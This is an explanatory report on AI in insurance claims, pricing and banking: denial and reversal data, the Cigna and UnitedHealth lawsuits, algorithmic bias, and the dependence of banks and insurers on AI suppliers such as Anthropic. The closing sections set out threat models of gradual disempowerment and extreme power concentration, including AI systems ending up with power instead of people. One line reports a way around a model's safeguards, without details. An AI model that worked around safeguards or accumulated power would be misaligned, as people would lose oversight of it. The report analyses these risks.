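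An insurer's income doesn't depend on what it pays out in a given year, so it gains when few people appeal. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. So insurers reversed about nine of every 100 refusals. Some of the other 91 were surely right, since doctors do order tests and treatments that patients don't need. American law requires most insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality, so they can't keep all of the savings as profit.

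### How often insurers refuse and reverse

The newest figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers the largest insurers in each market. A 2024 federal regulation required these insurers to publish the data for the first time in 2026.

| Standard requests, 2025 | Refused | Reversed, of those appealed |
|---|---|---|
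| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans | 18% | 43% |

The 12% for Medicare Advantage isn't directly comparable to the previous year's 7.7%, because KFF calculated the two figures differently. The 2024 figure counts every request equally, while the 2025 figure weights insurers by their number of members. The 2025 method gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which has the most members and refuses an unusually high share of requests.

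A refusal rate can also mislead. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and its competitor Elevance refused 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so both refused roughly 13 requests for every 100 members. Elevance may have required approval for many routine treatments that it nearly always allowed.

The high reversal rates are hard to interpret because the people who appeal may have the best cases, and some refusals are due only to missing paperwork. Still, patients and doctors left about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals unchallenged in 2024. If one in four of those was wrong, that would be about 900,000 mistakes, more than twice the roughly 380,000 refusals that insurers reversed on appeal.

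Automatic outside review may help explain why Medicare Advantage has the highest reversal rate. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at a first appeal when they know an independent reviewer will see the case next.

Medical disagreement accounts for few denials in marketplace plans, at least for claims after treatment. KFF found that insurers cited lack of medical necessity for only 5% of in-network denials in 2024. Administrative reasons, such as missing information or duplicate claims, made up 25%, and "other" made up 36%. Software that catches errors before a hospital sends the bill could prevent many of these denials without a dispute.

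### Cigna's bulk reviews

Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for the procedure. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

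Patients sued that July, alleging that Cigna had broken a California law requiring an individual review. Cigna called the suit baseless. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company's statement that "only a small subset of services" go through PxDx.

In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment. Patients evidently find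 it hard to tell whether software contributed to a refusal, and so to challenge the software.

In August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained in the suit against Cigna. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna, 2026) states that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and proposes that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a class of patients. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. ProPublica's account of the batches rests on Cigna's own documents, but no court has yet decided whether the practice was illegal.

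### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

Lokken's estate and other Medicare Advantage members are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire employees who departed from them. They also allege that the company made appeals pointless by issuing new refusals soon after patients won,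 and by paying the few claims that got close to the end of Medicare's four-stage appeal process so that none reached a court.

UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover a patient, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case and decides. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson described the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan.

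The court has not ruled on who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided whether the case could continue, assuming the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeal process before they can sue, but the judge excused these plaintiffs because of the alleged tactics. He also decided that federal Medicare law overrode five of their seven claims. The two that survived rest on a sentence in UnitedHealth's plan documents telling members that its clinical staff and physicians decide on their care.

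This is a fragile basis for a check on UnitedHealth, which wrote the contract, as repeat players usually do, and could leave that sentence out of future plans. Still, the plaintiffs have won access to documents that ordinary appeals would not have given them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 about how the tool works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and whether the tool was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

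Three pieces of evidence, of differing strength, are already public. The most famous is a "90% error rate", based on the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so their success is weak evidence about the denials that were not appealed.

A 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee found, from UnitedHealth's records, that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so either could have caused the increase.

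Potter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, it weakens the company's defence considerably, because even if a doctor signs every refusal, coordinators with a target to meet have a reason to send the doctor more cases.

A trial is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended an earlier deadline in a September *Minute Entry* and told the two sides to propose new dates. Georgetown Law's list of the main filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling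 on the class or the merits. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

### Medicare pays contractors to find waste

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorisation for very few services, with about two requests a year for every 100 people. On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington). In the pilot, private technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, including nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes, which treat severe wounds.

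Medicare pays each company a share of the money that its reviews save. If the share were 15%, a company would earn $750 for refusing a $5,000 treatment and nothing for approving it. But Medicare also requires a human clinician to make each refusal, lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like, and bases a company's payment partly on how well it performs its reviews.

A Medicare Advantage insurer has a similar reason to refuse treatment, but it might have to pay for more care if the patient gets sicker, and it might lose her to another plan. A WISeR contractor faces neither risk, so patients' protection depends mostly on how carefully Medicare audits the refusals.

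The waste is real, however. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far faster than the number of wounds could plausibly have risen. An earlier prior authorisation pilot for non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and Medicare expanded it nationwide.

Reversal rates are one way to test whether the payment terms distort WISeR's decisions. In 2022, Medicare's older programmes, whose contractors don't receive a share of savings, reversed 28.7% of the refusals that people appealed, compared with more than 80% in Medicare Advantage. If appeals overturn far more than 28.7% of WISeR's refusals, the companies are probably refusing too much.

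### A tool that predicted cost instead of illness

Software can also treat patients unfairly when nobody intends to refuse them anything. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science*. They studied a commercial tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing attention for people with several serious conditions. They compared the tool's scores with the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital.

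The tool predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, without using race, and treated that cost as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

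The mistake was choosing to predict cost. The tool did so about equally well for both groups, so an insurer that checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness reduced the bias by 84%. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, to show that the tool didn't discriminate or stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and others published a guide for organisations to look for the same mistake in their own software.

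nH Predict could have a related weakness. It learns from past patients, and how long they stayed in rehabilitation probably depended in part on when their insurers stopped paying. If so, the tool would present earlier refusals as evidence of how much care people need.

### Patients' letters and hospitals' bills

Several services now write appeals for patients. Fight Health Insurance, which the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts letters for free. Claimable, a start-up, charges about $40 an appeal and has reported that more than 80% of its appeals succeed.

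That figure is weak evidence that AI helps patients win appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about the same share of all appealed refusals in 2024, including those appealed without AI. Marketplace insurers reversed only 34% of appealed claims, but Claimable's cases were probably stronger than average, because its customers had decided that their case was worth paying for and the company concentrates on treatments for which it can cite good medical evidence. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of people who had just been refused and compare how many in each half got the treatment.

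The tools could help a lot even if a smaller share of appeals succeeded, because so few people appeal now. Suppose they doubled the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that patients appeal, from 11.5% to 23%, and the success rate fell to 60% because the added cases were weaker. Insurers would then reverse about 570,000 refusals a year instead of 380,000. As in the earlier example of the $600 claim, insurers could wipe out this gain by automating their defence. That would be harder in Medicare Advantage, where cases that patients lose go automatically to an outside reviewer.

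An appeals tool also can't help someone who doesn't know she can appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they had a right to an outside review, compared with 58% of those with Medicare. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

Doctors and hospitals handle many appeals for their patients, and they deal with insurers repeatedly and have their own money at stake. Premier, which provides purchasing and consulting services to hospitals, estimated from a survey that hospitals and other providers spent $25.7 billion in 2023 trying to get insurers to pay claims, including about $18 billion on claims that insurers eventually paid. Premier's customers have an interest in a high estimate, but even half that amount would be a large expense.

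Hospitals are also using AI to bill more. An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient, writes the notes and may suggest billing codes. Fuller notes can justify a more expensive code for the same visit. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported that its doctors' billable work and the number of serious diagnoses they recorded per visit both rose by more than 10% after it adopted a scribe. Some of this is probably work that doctors used to do without charging for it, and some may be exaggeration, but billing data alone can't separate the two.

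Insurers have begun to respond. In 2025 Cigna announced that it would pay a lower rate for some of the most expensive office visits if the diagnosis didn't seem to justify the billing code, unless the doctor sent records to support it. Insurers do something similar to the hospitals' practice when they are the ones being paid. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, and the commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that intensive recording of diagnoses would raise the government's payments to them by about $40 billion in 2025.

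Patients gain little from this second contest, over billing codes. Suppose a scribe turns a $100 visit into a $140 one and the patient pays a fifth of the bill. She owes $28 instead of $20 for the same conversation. If the insurer's software cuts the bill back to $100, she saves the $8, but her premiums help pay for that software and the hospital's prices cover the cost of its own. She benefits when the doctor's software obtains approval for a treatment, because then she and the doctor want the same thing. So the automated appeals that help patients are mostly those over prior authorisation, while automated disputes over billing codes are largely about money changing hands between two big institutions.

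### Finer prediction in car, home and life insurance

In other kinds of insurance, companies mostly use AI to set prices. A common worry is that better prediction will break up risk pools, the groups of people whose premiums pay for each other's losses. Suppose 1,000 homeowners each have a $300,000 house. For 900 of them, the chance of losing it each year is 0.1%, and for the other 100 it is 1%. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $570 a year to cover its expected losses. An insurer that can tell them apart charges the low-risk homeowners $300 and the high-risk ones $3,000, and some of the high-risk homeowners will go without insurance.

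The insurer expects to pay out the same $570,000 if everyone stays insured, so better prediction mainly shifts the cost between customers. As in lending, the insurer's gain depends on whether its competitors can predict equally well.

Some of the best evidence comes from wildfire insurance in California, where the economist Judson Boomhower and colleagues found that insurers with cruder measures of wildfire risk charged more in high-risk areas or avoided them altogether. These insurers had reason to fear that competitors with better models would take the safer houses and leave them with the riskier ones. More precise prediction can therefore keep some insurers in an area that others have left, though owners of the riskiest houses still face very high prices.

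Many American car insurers offer a discount to drivers who let a device or an app record how they drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied one large insurer's programme and found that drivers became about 30% safer while monitored. Both the drivers and the insurer gained. Joining was voluntary, and the pool of unmonitored drivers did not collapse. But the insurer kept the data to itself, which gave it an advantage in competing for the safe drivers it had identified. Jin and Vasserman estimated that forcing it to share the data would have backfired, because it would have offered smaller discounts for joining and fewer drivers would have signed up. This is a reason to be cautious about laws that make companies share data they paid to collect, though giving drivers the right to take their own records to another insurer might do less harm.

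Alma Cohen found a similar advantage at an Israeli car insurer in the 1990s, when insurers there didn't share customers' claims records. The company made higher profits on returning customers with good records than on new ones, because it lowered their prices by less than their risk had fallen. Other insurers couldn't see that these customers were low-risk.

Life insurers have the opposite problem when customers know more about their own risks than insurers do. Emily Oster and colleagues found that Americans who carried the gene for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance. If many more people knew their risks this precisely and insurers didn't, premiums would rise and healthy people would drop out. An insurance pool can collapse if either insurers or customers predict risk too well.

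Prices can also reflect how likely a customer is to leave. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that insurers had been raising prices at each renewal for home and car customers who didn't shop around. About six million people would have saved a total of £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average price for their risk. Since January 2022 British insurers may not quote a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one, but the rule doesn't limit how finely they predict risk.

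## Whether power passes to the companies that supply the AI

Banks usually had more power than the fintech companies that relied on their licences and customers. The companies that develop AI models may be harder to control. Upstart, a fintech company, still depends on banks for much of its business, but Anthropic or OpenAI could lose any one bank and keep thousands of other customers. If banks, courts and insurers come to rely on a few such suppliers, they might gain power over the public but lose some of their own power to the suppliers.

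Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that the danger of power passing to an AI supplier is greatest when people need its service, it is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. Size alone doesn't give a supplier this power. The article reviews other research, so it offers a test to apply but no new measurements.

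### What it costs to leave

A supplier can raise its price until the customer would do better elsewhere. Suppose an insurer pays $5 million a year for a model whose work is worth $20 million a year to it. A rival model would cost $4 million a year and do work worth $18 million. Moving to the rival would cost $6 million in testing, training and new software, or $2 million a year spread over three years. The insurer is $15 million a year ahead now and would be $12 million ahead with the rival, so its supplier could raise the price to almost $8 million. If the insurer had designed its systems so that moving cost only $600,000, the limit would be about $6.2 million. If it had no alternative, the limit would be $20 million.

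So far, prices for one of the most sought-after models have come down. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that it cost $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) of input and $125 per million of output, five times as much as the company's best widely available model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices for a more capable successor starting at $8 and $40, 68% lower. The cost of a whole job may have fallen by more or less than that, because models differ in how many tokens they use.

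Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit suppliers' power. A bank that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price, read the bank's files or switch the model off. These models usually trail the best closed ones, and running them takes engineers and hardware that a small bank or a county court may not have. A slightly weaker model is probably good enough to pick quotations out of a debt file, but it is a worse choice for finding security flaws, because an attacker might have the stronger model. Lending decisions are less exposed to suppliers' power for now, since banks don't widely use generative AI to make them.

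Marciniak points out that models from different developers may run on the same company's cloud. A bank that switched between two such models would still depend on the same cloud provider.

Insurers have rented decision software for decades, and how much control they kept has varied. Allstate used Colossus, which came from an outside supplier, but could still choose which settlements went into the data behind the software's recommendations. Humana was more exposed when it used naviHealth, because naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth, a competitor of Humana.

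### The software that runs small banks

Small banks already depend heavily on the suppliers of their core systems, the software that tracks every balance, payment and interest charge. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that three companies, Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS, supplied more than 70% of American banks in 2022. Contracts typically last for years, and a bank that changes supplier has to move all its accounts without cutting customers off from their money.

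Revell (2026), in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*, argues that company-wide AI licences give community banks a way around the suppliers of their core banking software. For instance, a bank's staff could use AI to build a report or small tool that they would once have had to buy.

Using an AI developer's tool would reduce what the bank buys from its core supplier, but the tool would still need to read balances from the core system. The supplier could charge for the connection or include it free with its own AI product. The AI developer would then depend, as fintech companies did, on something another firm controls. AI could threaten core suppliers more seriously if it made moving a bank's records to a new system much cheaper. In that case, banks should start to get lower prices when they renew their contracts, even if few of them leave.

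### Losing access in an afternoon

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reason for the order, which the company understood to be the existence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Mythos came back first, for American organisations that the government trusted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide at the end of the month.

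This probably did banks little harm. Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short for anyone to build much on it. An insurer that relied on a single model to process its claims would have fared much worse over those two weeks.

The episode also suggests that power doesn't pass entirely to suppliers, because Anthropic lost control of its own product for more than two weeks. Some of the power over rented AI belongs to the government that can give the supplier orders. A German bank has even less influence over that government than an American bank does.

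### What suppliers learn from their customers

*Banks should consider Palantir CEO's critique of OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cao, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has accused the leading AI developers of overcharging customers and taking their intellectual property. Palantir sells its own AI software to large organisations, so it benefits if they distrust the developers. The developers' standard business contracts generally rule out training on a customer's data without permission.

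Suppliers set conditions on data, however. Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Mythos models for 30 days by default, to check for misuse. It is preparing an alternative in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's own systems. When it introduced the 30-day rule for Fable, it acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with customers. A bank that dislikes the rule can negotiate, wait for the alternative or use another model.

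A supplier can also learn a lot from its customers without training on their files. While helping its first Mythos customers look for security flaws, Anthropic developed tools that it later offered to other trusted security teams, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It also sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes. CrowdStrike, one of those first customers, sells security software too. Anthropic is building Mythos into its partners' products, so it both supplies them and, to some extent, competes with them.

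JPMorgan gained about three years' experience of online small business lending from its deal with OnDeck. When a company rents AI, the supplier might gain the experience instead. A developer that had helped a hundred insurers automate their claims would know a great deal about running a claims department, although it would still need a licence to sell insurance.

### Large firms and small ones

If AI mainly helps firms that are already large, AI suppliers may be less of a threat to those firms than to their smaller rivals. The best historical evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina and three other economists. They used CVs and job advertisements to measure how heavily American firms invested in AI workers during the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster, mostly by creating new products. This growth was mainly among firms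 that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

In the past, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists. Now a small firm can rent a good model for the price of a subscription, which might narrow the gap with large firms. Census data still show large firms well ahead in adopting AI, but this raises concentration only if they then take customers from small firms. Most executives have yet to see AI affect their firm's productivity, so it is probably too early to see much change in market shares.

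Timmerman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, counted AI patents filed between 2000 and 2020 by companies that also held finance-related patents. At the start of the period, nonfinancial companies, including technology firms, had nearly four times as many AI patents per firm as banks. Banks' average then grew faster than any other group's. Large diversified banks drove the increase, while smaller regional banks contributed little.

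Timmerman measured the concentration of patents in two ways and got different results. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so ten firms with 10% each score 1,000 and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Banks scored highest, with other financial firms 79% lower and nonfinancial companies 88% lower. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every firm has the same number of patents, towards 1, when a single firm has them all. It was about 0.61 for nonfinancial companies and 0.31 for banks.

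The index is high for banks partly because few of them hold these patents, and it stayed roughly flat over the two decades. The Gini coefficient rose for every type of firm. Timmerman concludes that the technological gap between large and small banks may be widening, and that banks may have few outside AI suppliers to choose from.

The paper's patent data shows more about who can build AI than about who can use it. Most small banks hold no patents and so don't appear in the data, but they can rent a model that somebody else invented. Still, a bank that can build its own AI has more bargaining power with suppliers. Unlike a bank with three branches, JPMorgan can credibly threaten to do without a particular vendor.

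### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale in April because it could help attackers as well as defenders. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named. In a June letter, Representative Maxine Waters listed five banks that had said they had access: JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). All five are among the largest in the country.

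Banks without access to the model asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, according to an April Reuters report in the Gulf Times. At that point, senior European banking sources knew of no European bank that had it. By the end of the month, some European banks were days or weeks away from getting access, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026).

The terms favoured those inside the programme. Anthropic offered them and other Mythos customers $100 million in usage credits, and a nondisclosure agreement required programme members to keep their findings within the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that the company dropped this restriction in May, about six weeks after the launch, so partners could warn regulators, other banks and the public. Some sharing had apparently already begun, because Reuters reported a few days earlier that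 large banks were passing information to smaller ones.

Smaller banks therefore got warnings second-hand, along with Anthropic's general security advice and a scanning product that ran on its less powerful models. Reuters' sources said the cost of Mythos and a lack of computing power were barriers for these banks. Some community bankers told ProSight, a financial industry association, that they would rely on industry groups and big banks. Their trade body, the ICBA, took their concerns to Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said a lack of access was no excuse for delay, according to Digital Today.

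In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on any one of most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, a standard that almost no small bank could meet. Waters asked the large banks what they had needed to qualify, besides being important to the global financial system, and how they were sharing what they found.

Many of the new partners were software vendors, which may have helped small banks more than using Mythos themselves would have. A small bank mostly runs code that other companies wrote, so it often can't fix a flaw it finds and has to wait for the vendor's patch. Independent Banker warns that a slow vendor could leave the bank too little time to protect itself.

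The head start was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the launch of Fable 5, a public version, less than three months after Mythos, though Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of the security work that made Mythos valuable. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that any company on the Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan its code. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't use the model directly. Anthropic now also lets security teams apply for direct access.

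A lead of four or five months in finding security flaws does little to entrench the banks with early access, particularly since a fix to shared software protects every bank that uses it. Early access to a model much better at judging borrowers would be more worrying. The banks that had it would have no reason to share what they learned, and could use those months to win the safest customers from their rivals.

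### Which bank the chatbot names

AI companies can also gain power over banks without selling them anything. People increasingly ask a chatbot which account or card to choose. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reports that the credit bureau Experian and the lenders Synchrony and Klarna are betting that people no longer start their search for financial products on a bank's website.

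The evidence is mixed on whether AI recommendations favour newcomers or incumbents. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended the fintech company Mercury for small-business banking far more often than licensed institutions (Crosman, 2026, *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks*). In consumer banking, a study of five AI services found that JPMorgan, the largest incumbent, did best, with nearly a third of the "mindshare" (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete*). JPMorgan holds a little over a tenth of American deposits, so if mindshare roughly means the share of mentions, the chatbots mentioned it well beyond its share of deposits.

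Mercury's success also brings business to some licensed banks. According to NerdWallet, partner banks, including Choice Financial Group and Column, provide Mercury's banking services. When a chatbot sends a customer to Mercury, the customer's deposit therefore leaves one bank and may go to another, with Mercury as the intermediary.

This evidence doesn't show that AI companies are steering customers on purpose. American Banker's *Do you know what Gen AI is saying about your bank?* describes a study in which four chatbots gave different answers to basic questions about banks, and the answers changed as the testers kept asking. Unreliable answers can still lose a bank customers, but an AI company would need much more control over its chatbot's answers before it could sell banks a place in them.

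If it had that control, who gained would depend largely on how it ranked the banks. Suppose two banks would each earn $300 from a new customer at today's prices. If the assistant recommends the bank that pays the higher commission, the two will bid the commission up towards $300, and the AI company will take most of the profit without needing a banking licence. If it recommends the better deal for the customer, the banks will give up profit by cutting their prices instead, and she could gain nearly $300.

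The consulting firm Accenture estimates that even a small shift in pricing could put about 22% of American banks' pretax income at risk, according to an opinion piece in American Banker. Accenture sells advice to banks, so it has a reason to alarm them. In its survey, 55% of customers said they would trust a generative AI platform to run an assistant that managed all their banking.

Banks can't stop chatbots from recommending competitors by locking agents out of customers' accounts, because a chatbot doesn't need to see an account to make a recommendation. Switching to an open-weight model wouldn't help either, since the customer chooses which assistant to ask. Municipal Credit Union in New York is planning its own chatbot (Pizzolato, 2026, *Why Municipal Credit Union is developing its own chatbot*). That might help it keep its members, but someone who has never heard of the credit union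 will probably ask ChatGPT.

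## How entrenched institutions could lead to extreme concentration of power

A bank can overcharge its customers for decades without threatening anyone's vote. Something more has to happen before that kind of advantage becomes extreme power concentration, and writers who fear the outcome don't always list the steps in between. Spelled out, the argument has five:

1. AI increases the advantage that established institutions have over the people they deal with.
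2. The institutions come to need fewer workers and less cooperation from the public.
3. Suing, appealing and switching lose their force.
4. The winners turn their economic gains into political influence.
5. The result resists reversal.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a case extreme only if AI helps one actor or a small group acquire power, they severely disempower most people, and the arrangement then reinforces itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it. A cartel of lenders that overcharged a whole country would not qualify as long as voters could elect a government to break it up.

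### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of how people could lose power without anyone planning it. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choice, but more because they can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate them and limits how badly it can treat them. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official may apply a harsh rule gently. If AI did most of this work, the government would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

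Competition would speed this up. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from one another. Kulveit and colleagues think people might get richer while losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. The borrower in the earlier example experienced this on a small scale, since her bank's new model saved her money but made leaving more expensive. In a worse version, people struggle to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

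Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the researcher Rose Hadshar estimated that oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has stayed a democracy. Its institutions may have been strong enough before the oil money arrived, or 30% may be too small a share to weaken democracy. If the size of the share matters most, Norway's example is not very reassuring, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

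Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, about how a small group of people could end up in control. The group might use AI to seize an institution, grow so rich that it could ignore institutions, or make it hard for everyone else to see what was happening. She expects some combination of these. Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A small group with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade so many people to take part. Under gradual disempowerment, AI systems might end up with the power instead of people, but Hadshar thinks the two accounts overlap so much that separating them is mostly a matter of convenience.

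The sociologist Michael Mann divided power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Someone with one kind can often use it to gain some of another, as when a company pays for a political campaign, but usually only to a limited extent. All four have depended on large numbers of people to believe, work, fight and administer, so automation could loosen the limits on all of them. Banks and insurers hold mostly economic power, and courts hold a kind of political power. None of them commands an army or shapes what most people believe, so they are far from controlling a country.

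### What lending, courts and insurance can show

The evidence from lending, courts and insurance on whether AI increases incumbents' advantage is mixed. Credit card lenders protected their lead by withholding payment data once it became valuable to rivals, and the ten largest filers' share of debt suits rose in all six states for which Pew had figures. But when Britain made large banks share data on small businesses, other lenders won some of those customers. Incumbents' advantage seems to grow where they hold something outsiders need and no law makes them share it, so whether AI increases that advantage depends heavily on policy.

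There is much less evidence that institutions' need for people has fallen. Upstart automates most of its loans, but nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment. Even a bank with no staff would still want customers' deposits, and American banks have shown how much they want to keep deposits that pay no interest. Banks would stop caring about ordinary customers only if those customers became poor compared with whoever else had money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American output has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would be the sign to look for, but a study of lenders can't predict it.

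Debt courts come closest to an institution that already works without the people it decides about, because most defendants never respond. The faulty default judgments in Los Angeles fit the theory that an institution serves people badly when it doesn't need them. But the courts issued them without AI, and the few minutes staff spend on each file would explain the errors about as well.

Evidence from banks, courts and insurers is best suited to testing the claim that suing, appealing and switching providers become less effective, and so far it does not support that claim. These checks were already weak. Since chatbots arrived, more people have sued without a lawyer and won settlements, though the other side's automation could still reverse those gains.

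*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that people will keep their votes and formal authority but lose the ability to contest decisions. Nothing in lending, courts or insurance is close to that yet. Patients suing Cigna, for instance, have obtained its internal documents. But most of the data concerns people who contest one decision at a time. A patient could win every appeal and still have no say in her insurer's rules, and people need influence over the rules to keep an institution in check.

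### How far economic power would have to travel

There is less evidence for the political part of the argument. Incumbents influence the rules that apply to them. American bank groups fought the rule on sharing customer data, but the regulator decided to rewrite it only after a change of leadership, so we can't tell from this case how much the banks' efforts mattered. Influence over banking rules is also not the same as influence over elections or the police.

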